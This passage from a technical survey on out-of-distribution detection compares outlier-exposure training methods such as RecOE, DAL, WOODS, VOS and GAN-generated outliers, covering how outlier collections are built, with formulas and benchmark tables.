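$$E_j(x) = \bigl\|\hat z_j - U_jU_j^{\top}\hat z_j\bigr\|^2$$

This is the squared length of the part outside the subspace. The detection score is $S(x) = E_{\text{aux}}(x) - E_{\text{in}}(x)$, where "aux" refers to the auxiliary, or training, outliers. A high score indicates a familiar input.

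For example, suppose features have three dimensions, both groups have the same average, and an input's centred features are (0.6, 0.3, 0.2). If the ID subspace is the first axis, the error is $0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.13$. If the outlier subspace is the second axis, the error is $0.6^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.40$. The score is 0.27, so the input fits the ID subspace better.

Training adds three terms to the classification loss:

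- The fitting term lowers each group's error in its own subspace.
- The separation term, $\max(0,\,m-E)$, raises each group's error in the other subspace until it reaches a margin $m$.
- The orthogonality term, $\|U_{\text{in}}^{\top}U_{\text{aux}}\|_F^2$, discourages the two subspaces from sharing directions.

Training updates the network and both subspaces together. Removing the separation term raised FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 4.4% to 29.2%, and removing the fitting term raised it to 14.9%. Removing the orthogonality term changed it by only 0.4 points. On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues set the margin to 5, but vectors built this way can't have an error above 4, so the separation term never switches off.

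The comparison between RecOE and fine-tuning used the same outliers for both methods, with Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-10 and a version of the larger ImageNet-21K collection for ImageNet. In-distribution (ID) inputs are again the positive class for FPR95.

| Method | Training outliers | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-10: AUROC | ImageNet: FPR95 | ImageNet: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ (post-hoc) | None | 19.6 | 95.9 | 49.5 | 88.1 |
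| OE | Real images | 13.8 | 97.5 | 61.9 | 81.6 |
| Energy training | Real images | 18.2 | 90.9 | 66.9 | 79.9 |
| RecOE | Real images | 4.4 | 98.7 | 36.3 | 91.1 |

RecOE has by far the best averages. Its accuracy on known classes is almost the same as OE's, but each CIFAR-10 training epoch takes about 18% longer. On ImageNet, OE and energy training do worse than Mahalanobis++, which needs no outliers and scores inputs by how far their features are from those of the training data. The advantage of outlier training can therefore depend on using features as well as logits.

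RecOE's results vary widely between test sets. On ImageNet it missed only 8% of the iNaturalist images, which are photographs of plants and animals, but 55% of the textures. Mahalanobis++ missed 50% of the iNaturalist images and 6% of the textures. ImageNet-21K probably contains many species like those in iNaturalist, which may have helped RecOE on that set.

In a separate ImageNet comparison, RecOE missed 41% of near outliers, while the best competing method missed 63%. On far outliers, RecOE missed 31% and Mahalanobis++ missed 28%.

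The second subspace contributes little. Training and scoring with only the ID subspace gave an FPR95 of 38.2% on ImageNet, against 36.3% for the full method. When Shen and colleagues froze the pretrained network and learned only the two subspaces, FPR95 was 46.8%. This was slightly better than Mahalanobis++ and took about a tenth of the training time of full RecOE, so outliers can help somewhat even when retraining the network would take too long.

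RecOE did less well when the ID data and the training outliers came from the same collection. Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers. RecOE lowered FPR95 from OE's 69.2% to 63.6%, but its AUROC was 80.8%, five points below OE's. When the source is shared, the network can't separate the two groups by how each collection was photographed or processed. Some of RecOE's larger gains may depend on such differences. Shen and colleagues also offer no guarantee for outliers unlike those in training.

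## Collecting real outliers for training

The losses compared so far offer no guarantee for inputs unlike the training outliers, so detection depends heavily on which outliers a developer collects. Because no collection can include every kind of input a classifier might receive, a useful one has to teach the network to flag unfamiliar inputs that the collection lacks.

### Variety, size and resemblance

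Hendrycks and colleagues tested the effect of outlier variety by training CIFAR-10 detectors with outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which averages precision, the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, over thresholds that catch anything from a few outliers to all of them. The tests had one outlier for every five ID images, so random guessing would score about 17%.

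| Training outliers for CIFAR-10 | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2 |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5 |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1 |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5 |

Going from 10 classes to 30 helps a good deal, but classes beyond the fiftieth add almost nothing. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so adding classes also added images. Two other results separate variety from size better. The 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, which cover only ten classes, hardly improved a CIFAR-100 detector, but 50,000 images from Tiny Images worked almost as well as unrestricted use of that collection. Both sets had the same number of images, so variety probably made the difference.

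Ten outlier classes helped the CIFAR-10 detector a lot but the CIFAR-100 detector very little. This may be because a network with 100 known classes has many more boundaries to learn, and outliers from ten classes lie near only a few of them.

The exact source of the outliers can matter less. For the film-review classifier, replacing Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books, raised the average AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

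Superficial differences between outliers and in-distribution data can spoil the training, particularly with text. The Penn Treebank newswire used for the character-level language model is in lowercase and has a limited set of characters, while Wikipedia text has capitals and many other symbols. A network could lower its outlier loss by detecting capital letters, without learning anything about the content. It would then miss unfamiliar text in lowercase.

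Hendrycks and colleagues therefore converted the Wikipedia text to lowercase and removed characters that never occur in the newswire. For the text classifiers, they split the articles into sentences and filtered out the poor ones. They report that making the outliers more like the ID text significantly improved detection.

### Preparing a collection

These experiments suggest the following procedure:

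1. **Gather varied, real examples.** A broad collection is safer than a large number of images of a few things.
2. **Remove the known classes.** With labelled collections this is simple. Unlabelled collections need a classifier or a person to do the sorting.
3. **Remove near-duplicates of ID and test images.** An exact comparison misses copies that someone has cropped or compressed again, so it helps to compare features as well as pixels.
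4. **Match the formatting.** Outliers should have the same resolution, colour processing, file compression, letter case and length as the ID data.
5. **Check for remaining cues.** One way is to train a simple classifier on superficial properties such as sharpness or sentence length. If it can tell outliers from ID data, the main network can take the same shortcut.

Hendrycks and colleagues removed the Tiny Images pictures that also appear in CIFAR, but this left other photographs of known classes, such as dogs and trucks, among the outliers.

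We can estimate the harm from the ideal output of the confidence loss. Let $r$ be the frequency of a kind of image among the outliers divided by its frequency in the ID data. The probability that such an image is ID is then $1/(1+\lambda r)$. Suppose a tenth of the ID images show dogs, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If 1% of the outliers are dogs that look just like the ID ones, $r$ is 0.1, and the ideal top probability for a dog falls from 100% to 96%. If 10% of the outliers are such dogs, it falls to 70%. A filter that misses a few images therefore does little damage, but leaving in a common class can ruin detection for that class.

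Test outliers also need careful filtering. Hendrycks and colleagues tested their house-number classifier on photographed characters, after removing digits and letters that look like digits, such as "O" and "l".

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

Many of the early results relied on 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators built by running automatic web searches for tens of thousands of nouns. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that the collection's labels included racist and sexist slurs. The creators withdrew it that year and asked researchers to delete their copies.

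The withdrawal of Tiny Images makes old experiments harder to repeat and removes a source of unusually good training outliers for CIFAR. Mohseni and colleagues' detectors got worse when ImageNet photographs replaced Tiny Images as the outliers. Most developers also have to use less closely matched outliers because their training data, unlike CIFAR, was not drawn from a larger collection with millions of spare images in the same style.

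### Overlap between training and test outliers

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, argue that OE succeeds on standard benchmarks largely because its training outliers resemble the test outliers. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on six common outlier sets. They also ran four open-set tests, in which a network learns some classes and must reject others. Their training outliers were 300,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding those from CIFAR, Places or LSUN classes. They then repeated the experiment with YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million photographs from Flickr.

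The score in the table is the maximum logit, the highest class score before the softmax. All detection figures are AUROCs.

| Training | Six outlier sets | Four open-set tests | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 94.4 | 90.3 | 95.5 |
| OE with Tiny Images | 98.6 | 93.6 | 94.2 |
| OE with YFCC-15M | 97.6 | 88.6 | 95.5 |

OE with Tiny Images leaves little room for improvement on the six outlier sets. Wang and colleagues then moved to larger images and a ResNet-50, with separate tests for semantic and covariate shift. For semantic shift, they trained classifiers on some classes of ImageNet objects, birds, cars or aircraft, and used other classes as outliers. Each of these tests has an easy and a hard version, and the outlier classes in the hard version are more similar to the known ones. For covariate shift, they used corrupted photographs and artistic pictures of known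 ImageNet classes. They trained OE with either Places scenes or YFCC-15M as outliers.

| Test inputs | No outliers | OE with Places | OE with YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes, easy | 80.3 | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| New ImageNet classes, hard | 75.1 | 75.6 | 72.6 |
| New birds, easy | 88.3 | 79.2 | 75.2 |
| New birds, hard | 79.3 | 73.8 | 70.3 |
| New cars, easy | 94.0 | 91.0 | 84.0 |
| New cars, hard | 82.2 | 78.7 | 71.3 |
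| New aircraft, easy | 90.7 | 88.4 | 74.2 |
| New aircraft, hard | 82.6 | 79.2 | 66.6 |
| Corrupted photographs | 67.9 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Artistic pictures | 86.7 | 80.5 | 82.0 |

OE beats ordinary training only on new ImageNet classes, and only with Places as the outliers. Over the eight tests with new classes, the average AUROC is 84.1% without outliers, 81.0% with Places and 74.2% with YFCC-15M. (Wang and colleagues print 71.1% for the last figure, which does not match their individual results.)

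The last two rows are a questionable test of OE, since many users want a classifier to cope with covariate shift. Wang and colleagues also propose a measure that allows for this, called outlier-aware accuracy. It counts the detector as correct when it accepts an input the classifier labels correctly or rejects one the classifier labels wrongly. Averaged over thresholds, outlier-aware accuracy was 66.1% for ordinary training and 62.3% for OE with YFCC-15M, so OE did worse here too.

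To test their explanation, Wang and colleagues measured how far each set of test outliers lies from the training outliers. They scaled every feature vector to length 1 and, for each test outlier, took the average distance to its $K$ nearest training outliers. With $z_i$ for the features of test outlier $i$ and $z_{ik}$ for its $k$-th nearest neighbour, the distance over $n$ test outliers is

$$D = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(z_i, z_{ik})$$

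Detection got worse as this distance grew, and a second distance measure showed the same trend. In a combined search of the ID data and the training outliers, the images closest to each test outlier were training outliers on the small benchmarks, but were often ID images on the large ones.

#### How far overlap explains the results

The nearest-image search is weaker evidence than it looks because it used features from networks trained with OE. OE trains a network to respond to all the outliers it detects in much the same way. A test outlier's features may therefore be close to those of the training outliers because the network detects it, even if the images have little in common.

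YFCC-15M also helped on the small benchmark, where it improved detection three quarters as much as Tiny Images did. Results on individual test sets partly support the overlap explanation. On scenes from Places365, YFCC-15M gave an AUROC of 99.6%, compared with 97.3% for Tiny Images, perhaps because Wang and colleagues had removed scene categories from the Tiny Images set. But on two sets of resized photographs, detection was slightly worse with YFCC-15M than with no outliers in training.

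Overlap between training and test outliers cannot fully explain OE's results, though. When Wang and colleagues changed the training data to CIFAR-100 but kept the same six test sets, OE no longer helped on average. The AUROC was 79.8% without training outliers and 79.6% with them. Other researchers found a large gain from OE on CIFAR-100, so training details may also matter. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues got an AUROC of 98.6% with their own training settings but only 88.0% with OE's official ones.

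A simpler explanation for the large drops with YFCC-15M is that the outliers may have included birds, cars and aircraft. A broad set of Flickr photographs must contain many of them, and if they were not removed, training pushed the classifiers towards uniform outputs on objects they were supposed to recognise. That would explain why the AUROC on new aircraft fell by about 16 points with YFCC-15M but by only two or three with Places.

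The emoji tests in the OE paper are the clearest evidence that overlap is not strictly necessary. Training on natural photographs almost eliminated false alarms when the house-number classifier had to detect emojis. House numbers are a narrow kind of image, which may make emojis easy to detect. But OE also lowered FPR95 on icons and emojis from 59.1% to 0.0% for the Places365 classifier, which had learned 365 scene categories from 1.8 million photographs. It made no difference on the 69 scene categories missing from that classifier's training data.

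The outliers' closeness to the known classes seems to explain these results better than scale does. A network can flag outliers far from all the known classes without training on similar ones, but it apparently needs similar training examples to flag outliers close to a known class, because it can satisfy the outlier loss on ordinary photographs without learning the fine differences between one kind of bird and another. All the outliers in Wang and colleagues' large tests either belonged to new classes similar to the known ones or showed known classes, so the tests provide little evidence about how OE handles distant outliers at that scale.

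### Making better use of the outliers

A network soon learns to flag most images in a large outlier collection, and those images then add little to the loss. Some methods therefore mine the collection for hard examples. ATOM (2021) scores a random pool of outliers with the current network and trains on ones that the network still scores as familiar. POEM (2022) maintains a range of plausible boundaries between ID data and outliers. At each round, it picks one at random and trains on the outliers closest to that boundary.

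Mining for hard outliers has a drawback, because hard examples alone do not teach a network everything it needs to reject easy ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight in OE, detection improved on the hardest test outliers but got slightly worse on noise.

MixOE creates intermediate examples by blending each ID image $x$ with an outlier $x'$. The target is a blend in the same proportions:

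$$\tilde{x} = a\,x + (1-a)\,x', \qquad \tilde{t} = a\,y + (1-a)\,U$$

Here $y$ puts all the probability on the correct class and $U$ is uniform. For ten classes, an image that is 70% dog and 30% outlier gets a target of 73% for dog and 3% for every other class. Training on these targets should make the network's confidence fall gradually from familiar to unfamiliar images. But blending may not make up for a poor source of outliers, since Mohseni and colleagues saw little improvement from it with ImageNet photographs.

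#### Searching for the worst nearby outliers

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from a bound on how badly a detector can do on unseen outliers. They measure the gap between training and test outliers by the Wasserstein distance $W$. This is the least average distance that examples from one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. With high probability, and under some technical conditions, the trained network satisfies

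$$R_{\text{ID}} + \alpha R_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \min\bigl(R_{\text{ID}} + \alpha R_{\text{train}}\bigr) + \alpha L W + \text{sampling error}$$

$R_{\text{ID}}$ is the expected classification loss, and $R_{\text{train}}$ and $R_{\text{test}}$ are the expected losses on training and test outliers. The minimum is over all settings of the network's weights, $\alpha$ is the outlier weight, and $L$ limits how fast the outlier loss can change with distance. Collecting more images of the same kind reduces the sampling error but does not change $W$, so it cannot make up for not having the right kind of images.

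DAL trains on the worst distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the collected outliers. The gap term then becomes $\alpha L \max(W-\rho, 0)$. If $W$ is 12 and $\rho$ is 10, only 2 of the 12 units remain. But the network has to do well on every distribution within that distance, which raises the first term. If $\rho$ is too large, training can fail.

Searching over all distributions is impossible, so DAL changes the features of individual outliers:

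1. The network computes the features of each outlier, and the program adds a small random change $p$.
2. Ten steps of gradient ascent adjust $p$ to increase the outlier loss minus $\gamma\|p\|_1$, where $\|p\|_1$ is the total size of the change.
3. The program raises $\gamma$ if the average size of the changes exceeds $\rho$, and lowers it if the average is below $\rho$.
4. The network trains on the altered features together with ordinary ID images.

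DOE, an earlier method from the same group, alters the network's weights instead, which changes the outliers' features indirectly.

Wang, Fang and colleagues compared these methods on a Wide Residual Network, using 80 Million Tiny Images as the training outliers. The table shows the percentage of outliers the detector misses when it accepts 95% of ID images. The first two columns of figures are averages over five test sets.

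| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 4.7 | 43.1 | 29.4 |
| Energy training | 3.5 | 36.3 | – |
| ATOM | 2.8 | 37.8 | – |
| POEM | 2.8 | 34.8 | 35.1 |
| DOE | 4.0 | 41.0 | 29.8 |
| DAL | 2.7 | 29.7 | 25.5 |

DAL has the lowest miss rate in every column, and its lead is large on CIFAR-100. POEM misses fewer outliers than OE on average but more of the near-OOD images. Part of DAL's advantage may come from longer training, since it ran for 50 epochs while OE's recommended fine-tuning takes 10. DAL also has four settings in addition to the outlier weight.

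These tests are not a demanding check of the theory, because all the methods used outliers from the collection that contains CIFAR, and the gap DAL is meant to bridge was therefore probably small. DAL's value for a developer with poorly matched outliers is harder to judge. A search in feature space can find hard examples near the collected outliers, but it has no information about which directions real outliers will come from. Overly large changes could also move an outlier into a known class's region.

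### Unlabelled inputs gathered in use

A deployed classifier receives real outliers that its developer could use for training, but they are mixed with ordinary inputs, and sorting them by hand is laborious. Katz-Samuels and colleagues proposed WOODS in 2022 to learn from this unsorted mixture, which they call wild data. The method also needs a separate set of labelled ID examples.

The method treats detection as a constrained problem:

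$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \text{share of wild inputs accepted as ID}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \text{share of known ID inputs flagged} \le \alpha\\
& \text{classification loss} \le \tau
\end{aligned}$$

$\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. Suppose 1,000 wild inputs include 100 outliers, and $\alpha$ is 5%. Flagging everything would minimise the first line but violate the second. The detector can flag only about 45 of the 900 familiar inputs, so the best way to lower the number accepted is to flag as many of the 100 outliers as possible. In training, smooth losses replace the shares so that the network can learn by gradient descent.

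WOODS can train on unlabelled wild data, provided the data contains enough outliers. If 1% of the inputs are outliers, collecting 1,600 outliers takes 160,000 wild inputs. Outliers from the first few months may also differ from later ones.

### Collection outside the standard benchmarks

#### Diseased apple leaves

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested several methods with a classifier that sorts photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases. The classifier was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 8,527 leaf images. For outliers, Shah used 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a ready-made set of pictures chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them, and another 400 for validation.

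WOODS used the same 1,600 outliers, mixed with 1,505 unlabelled leaf images. The detection figures are AUROCs, and the accuracy figure weights the five leaf classes equally.

| Method | Training outliers | Accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, MSP | None | 93.4 | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Separate output per class | None | 94.2 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| OE | 1,600 | 93.6 | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
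| Energy training | 1,600 | 92.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| WOODS | 1,600, unlabelled | 91.6 | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 |
| Extra outlier class | 1,600 | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Even this small, borrowed collection made a great difference. MSP did no better than guessing on cars and flowers, and energy training raised the AUROC above 93% on every test set. (Shah also gives 58% for MSP on flowers, which is what reversing the sign of the score would produce. Either figure is poor.)

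On these results, the extra outlier class is the best choice for anyone who can retrain from the ImageNet weights. Shah names energy training the strongest practical method and treats the extra class as an approximate upper bound, because it assumes labelled outliers from the start. But the extra class needed no more information about the outliers than OE and energy training did, since both used the same 1,600 images and also treated them as known outliers. It did start again from the ImageNet weights, whereas the other two fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier at a much lower learning rate.

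An AUROC of almost 100% probably also means the test was easy. The leaf photographs come from orchards and look alike, so a network can do well by learning to recognise that kind of picture. Shah mentions leaves from other crops as a likely problem in practice, but did not test them. A leaf with an unknown disease would be even harder to flag, and neither ImageNet-O nor the test sets were designed to cover that case.

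The comparison also shows that labelling the outliers helps. OE, which uses those labels, averaged 88% over the three test sets, compared with 80% for WOODS. Giving each class its own output also averaged 80%, without using any outliers. Shah expects WOODS to do better in practice because deployed systems may meet a higher share of outliers than the half tested here. A higher share seems unlikely for an orchard tool that mostly receives pictures of apple leaves.

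With so few outliers to collect, the main difficulty was getting the training to work. OE from scratch did not train stably on this dataset, and a high outlier weight combined with a high learning rate made the network's outputs on ordinary leaves collapse towards uniform. WOODS was harder to train stably because it raises a penalty each time training breaks a constraint, and this penalty grew until the wild data dominated the loss and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah had to cap the penalty, cut one learning rate to a hundredth of its original value and double the permitted false-alarm rate.

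#### Time series

Giveaway cues are a severe problem in sensor recordings. Two heartbeat recordings can differ because of the patient, the device, the sampling rate or the processing. A network may learn only to recognise the device used to record the outliers.

*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) makes outliers optional in training. Its network, HyperTF, processes each series both as a sequence over time and as a set of frequencies. The network learns to place series of the same class close together, and the detector measures distances between features.

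The optional loss is a contrastive loss on the outliers, with other outliers and ID series as the negatives, so the outliers need no class labels. It does not push them towards a uniform output.

On the single-variable series of the UCR archive, HyperTF reached an AUROC of 93.9% on near-OOD data without outliers and 94.1% with them, while FPR95 fell from 12.9% to 12.6%. For far-OOD recordings of human activity, the AUROC rose from 99.1% to 99.3%. MSP reached 54.5% on the near-OOD data, so nearly all of HyperTF's improvement over MSP came from better use of the ID data. Lunardi and colleagues report that outliers, optionally mixed with ID series as in MixOE, help in settings with limited coverage. Given the small gains here, a developer could reasonably train without outliers.

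#### When outliers are few

Sometimes no large collection of outliers exists. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A system that translates from a less widely spoken language has few other texts to draw on. A system that listens for faults in industrial machines can record healthy machines indefinitely, but faults are rare and varied.

AP-OOD can train with any number of outliers, including none. A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a feature vector, and many detectors average these vectors. The average can hide an anomaly because unusual tokens can cancel each other out. AP-OOD learns which tokens to give more weight, then computes a squared distance between the text and the training data as a whole. The language model stays unchanged.

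With $N$ ID texts and $N'$ outliers, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N+N'}\Bigl[\sum_{\text{ID}} d^2 \;-\; \lambda\sum_{\text{outliers}} \ln\bigl(1-e^{-d^2}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The method treats $e^{-d^2}$ as the probability that a text is ID. An outlier at $d^2 = 0.1$ is given a 90% probability of being ID and has a loss of 2.35, while one at $d^2 = 3$ is given a 5% probability and has a loss of 0.05. Because the loss is summed over examples, a few outliers have little influence, but their influence grows as more are added. Without outliers, a different term keeps the distances from shrinking to zero.

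Hofmann and colleagues tested this on a model that summarises BBC news, using between 0 and 10,000 web texts as training outliers. Detection improved as they added outliers, and AP-OOD had a higher AUROC than three other methods at every number they tried. Even with no training outliers, its AUROC averaged 98.9% across four other sources of text, against 91.6% for the best alternative, and it missed 4.7% of outliers instead of 27.8%.

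AP-OOD's main translation results and its sound experiment used no outliers in training. For English-to-French translation, AP-OOD missed 70% of the test outliers on average, compared with 77% for the best alternative. In the sound experiment, the network was trained to recognise seven machines, and eight others were used as outliers. AP-OOD missed 22% of the unfamiliar recordings, and MSP missed 36%. These results do not measure how much a few real outliers would help in the two cases that motivated the method, because English and French are both widely spoken and an unfamiliar machine is not necessarily faulty.

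## Generating outliers when none can be collected

When real outliers are too rare or too expensive to collect, a developer can make artificial ones, usually from the training data, so the loss needs no outside images. But the developer still needs a way to determine where the known classes end, such as a noise level, a likelihood cut-off or an image generator already trained on billions of pictures.

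### Why noise fails

The simplest artificial outliers are training images with random noise added. Hendrycks and colleagues tried these with OE, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

Noise makes neighbouring pixels stop resembling each other in every small patch of an image. A network can reduce the outlier loss by detecting this effect, which is absent from a clean photograph of a bedroom. Capital letters in the Wikipedia text offered the same kind of shortcut. Lee and colleagues also found that real photographs made better training outliers than synthetic data for a house-number classifier.

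Useful artificial outliers therefore have to look enough like the training data to rule out such shortcuts, while still lying outside the known classes.

### A generator trained with the classifier

Lee and colleagues argue that outliers close to the known data are the most informative, and illustrate this with two classes of points in a plane. When they drew 100 training outliers from a square 100 units wide, the classifier stayed overconfident in areas around the two classes. When they drew 100 from a square 40 units wide, its confidence was low everywhere outside the classes, including the outer region that contained no training outliers. The smaller square has about a sixth of the area, so the same number of points covers it more densely. Images have thousands of pixels instead of two coordinates, so no practical number of outliers could cover the whole space.

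To make such outliers for images, Lee and colleagues train a generative adversarial network (GAN) alongside the classifier. A GAN has two parts. The generator $G$ turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. Ordinarily the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator can't tell from real ones. Lee and colleagues add the confidence loss to this contest:

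$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[-\ln p_y(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(U\|p(x'))\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G}[\ln(1-D(x'))]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights. The classifier lowers the second term by spreading its probability more evenly on generated images, and the generator lowers it by producing images on which the classifier is already unsure. The last two terms are the ordinary GAN loss, which keeps the generated images close to real ones. Together, these terms should push the generated images to the edge of the in-distribution data.

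Training alternates between updating the discriminator, the generator and the classifier. Lee and colleagues state that this procedure is guaranteed to converge because the objective always decreases, but the discriminator's step increases it.

In a second demonstration, on two-dimensional data, an ordinary GAN produced points in the dense middle of the data, while the new one produced points around the edge. However, the classifier had already trained on outliers from a square around the data, so its outputs could guide the generator to the edge. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, repeated the demonstration without first training the classifier on such outliers. Even after much tuning, the generated points covered only part of the edge and had little variety. The objective doesn't reward covering the whole edge,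 so a generator can score well by producing similar points in one place.

### Results with generated images

In Lee and colleagues' own tests, the GAN raised the share of Tiny ImageNet outliers caught from 14% to 35%, and the share of LSUN scenes from 14% to 39%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. It also raised classification accuracy by about a percentage point. Training on real house numbers as outliers had lowered both detection rates to about 10%.

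The method's loss needs no collected outliers, but Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each outlier set to choose the outlier weight, batch size and learning rate. Instead of tuning on outliers, Hendrycks and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings and used one network for all the test outliers. They then fine-tuned this GAN-trained network with OE, using real images from 80 Million Tiny Images. OOD is the positive class for FPR95.

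| Training data | Measure | No outliers | GAN images | GAN images, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |

The GAN raises AUROC by only one or two points, and on CIFAR-10 it increases false alarms. Adding real outliers then greatly improves results on both datasets. The GAN stage may have contributed nothing to that improvement, since ordinary networks fine-tuned with OE did even better in the main experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues did not try the GAN on larger images or text because it could not generate them reliably.

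### Confidence far from the data

Vernekar and colleagues also question whether outliers at the edge can make a classifier unsure further out. Their argument applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Moving away from the origin in a fixed direction $x$ eventually leads into a region that extends forever. From there on, at distance $t$,

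$$f_k(tx) = t\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants for class $k$ in that region. The logit with the steepest slope pulls ahead of the others, and its probability approaches 1.

Suppose a two-class network has slopes of 0.3 and 0.2 in some direction and equal constants. The top probability is 73% at a distance of 10 and 99.3% at a distance of 50. As the distance grows, the top probability approaches 1 unless two or more classes tie for the steepest slope, and training doesn't enforce such ties.

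Vernekar and colleagues tested this with two classes of points and training outliers close around them. A classifier trained with the confidence loss was highly confident on many distant points, while one with a reject class flagged them correctly. Both losses worked when the training outliers covered the whole test area. Training on outliers from Lee and colleagues' smaller square did make the classifier uncertain about distant points, perhaps because the square extended further from the classes than the outliers in this test.

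The proof doesn't carry over directly to images, since pixel values are bounded, so no image can be infinitely far away. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge this but also report confident predictions at moderate distances. They recommend a reject class when all the training outliers lie near the edge, but don't guarantee that it will work.

Lee and colleagues had found that a reject class did much worse than the confidence loss. With house numbers as training outliers for CIFAR-10, the reject class caught none of the Tiny ImageNet images, while the confidence loss caught 10%. The reject class probably just learned to recognise house numbers. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that the generated outliers may have followed the edge poorly, but that can't explain this result, because the training outliers were real images.

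### Sampling from a Gaussian in feature space

Generating whole images is difficult, and a detector can train on artificial features instead. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, developed this idea mainly for object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture and classify each one. Their method, virtual outlier synthesis, works as follows:

1. The program stores the features of up to 1,000 recent training objects per class.
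2. It computes the mean $\hat\mu_k$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ for all classes, which describes how the features vary around their means.
3. It draws 10,000 random feature vectors per class from the Gaussian distribution $\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu_k, \hat\Sigma)$.
4. It keeps the least likely vector for each class as an outlier.

An extra output then learns to separate these outliers from real objects by their energy. Du and colleagues start this step two thirds of the way through training, because the features don't separate the classes well enough before then.

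The method replaces the outlier collection with a cut-off and the assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. If the assumption held exactly, about one familiar object in 10,000 would have features as unlikely as the chosen outlier. The outlier is also not very far out, because in a Gaussian with 1,024 dimensions, the least likely of 10,000 samples is typically only about 9% further from the mean than an average sample, measured in standard deviations.

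Detection is sensitive to the cut-off. Keeping the ten least likely vectors instead of one lowered AUROC from 83.4% to 74.3%, although it also added more outliers to training. Du and colleagues call their outlier loss "hyperparameter-free" because it needs no energy margins, but raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.15 lowered AUROC to 77.5%. They made these comparisons on training-domain images with added speckle noise, so the test outliers did not influence the choice of settings.

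Du and colleagues compared several sources of outliers for a detector trained on PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 kinds of everyday object. The test outliers came from COCO, another collection of everyday scenes.

| Training outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Blends of known objects (best version) | 64.0 |
| Features of known objects with random noise added | 68.0 |
| Background regions proposed by the detector | 77.3 |
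| GAN images | 83.7 |
| Random noise in place of features | 86.0 |
| VOS | 88.7 |
| Real images from OpenImages, with OE | 90.2 |

VOS comes within 1.5 points of training on real outliers. Pure noise in feature space also does surprisingly well, less than three points behind VOS, so the Gaussian model accounts for only part of the benefit. Noise may work well there partly because features no longer contain the fine pixel patterns that make noisy images easy to recognise.

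Unlike a generated image, an artificial feature enters the network near its end, so the loss on it can't directly train the earlier layers to extract anything new from an image. If those layers give a moose and a horse nearly the same features, no outlier drawn in feature space can separate them.

For image classification on CIFAR-10, VOS lowered FPR95 from 51.1% to 24.9% on a Wide Residual Network, and accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points. The VOS paper lists an FPR95 of 37.3% for the GAN on the same type of network. That figure and the GAN's AUROC exactly match those in the OE paper, which used different test outliers and counted OOD as the positive class, whereas the VOS paper counted ID as positive. The 12-point gap between VOS and the GAN may therefore not reflect a fair comparison.

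### Replacing the Gaussian with nearest neighbours

Real classes need not form Gaussian clouds. A class of dogs might have separate clusters for portraits and for dogs running in a field, and a single Gaussian would put its mean in the gap between them. NPOS, from Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, therefore measures how isolated a feature vector is by the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training features:

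$$d_k(z) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|$$

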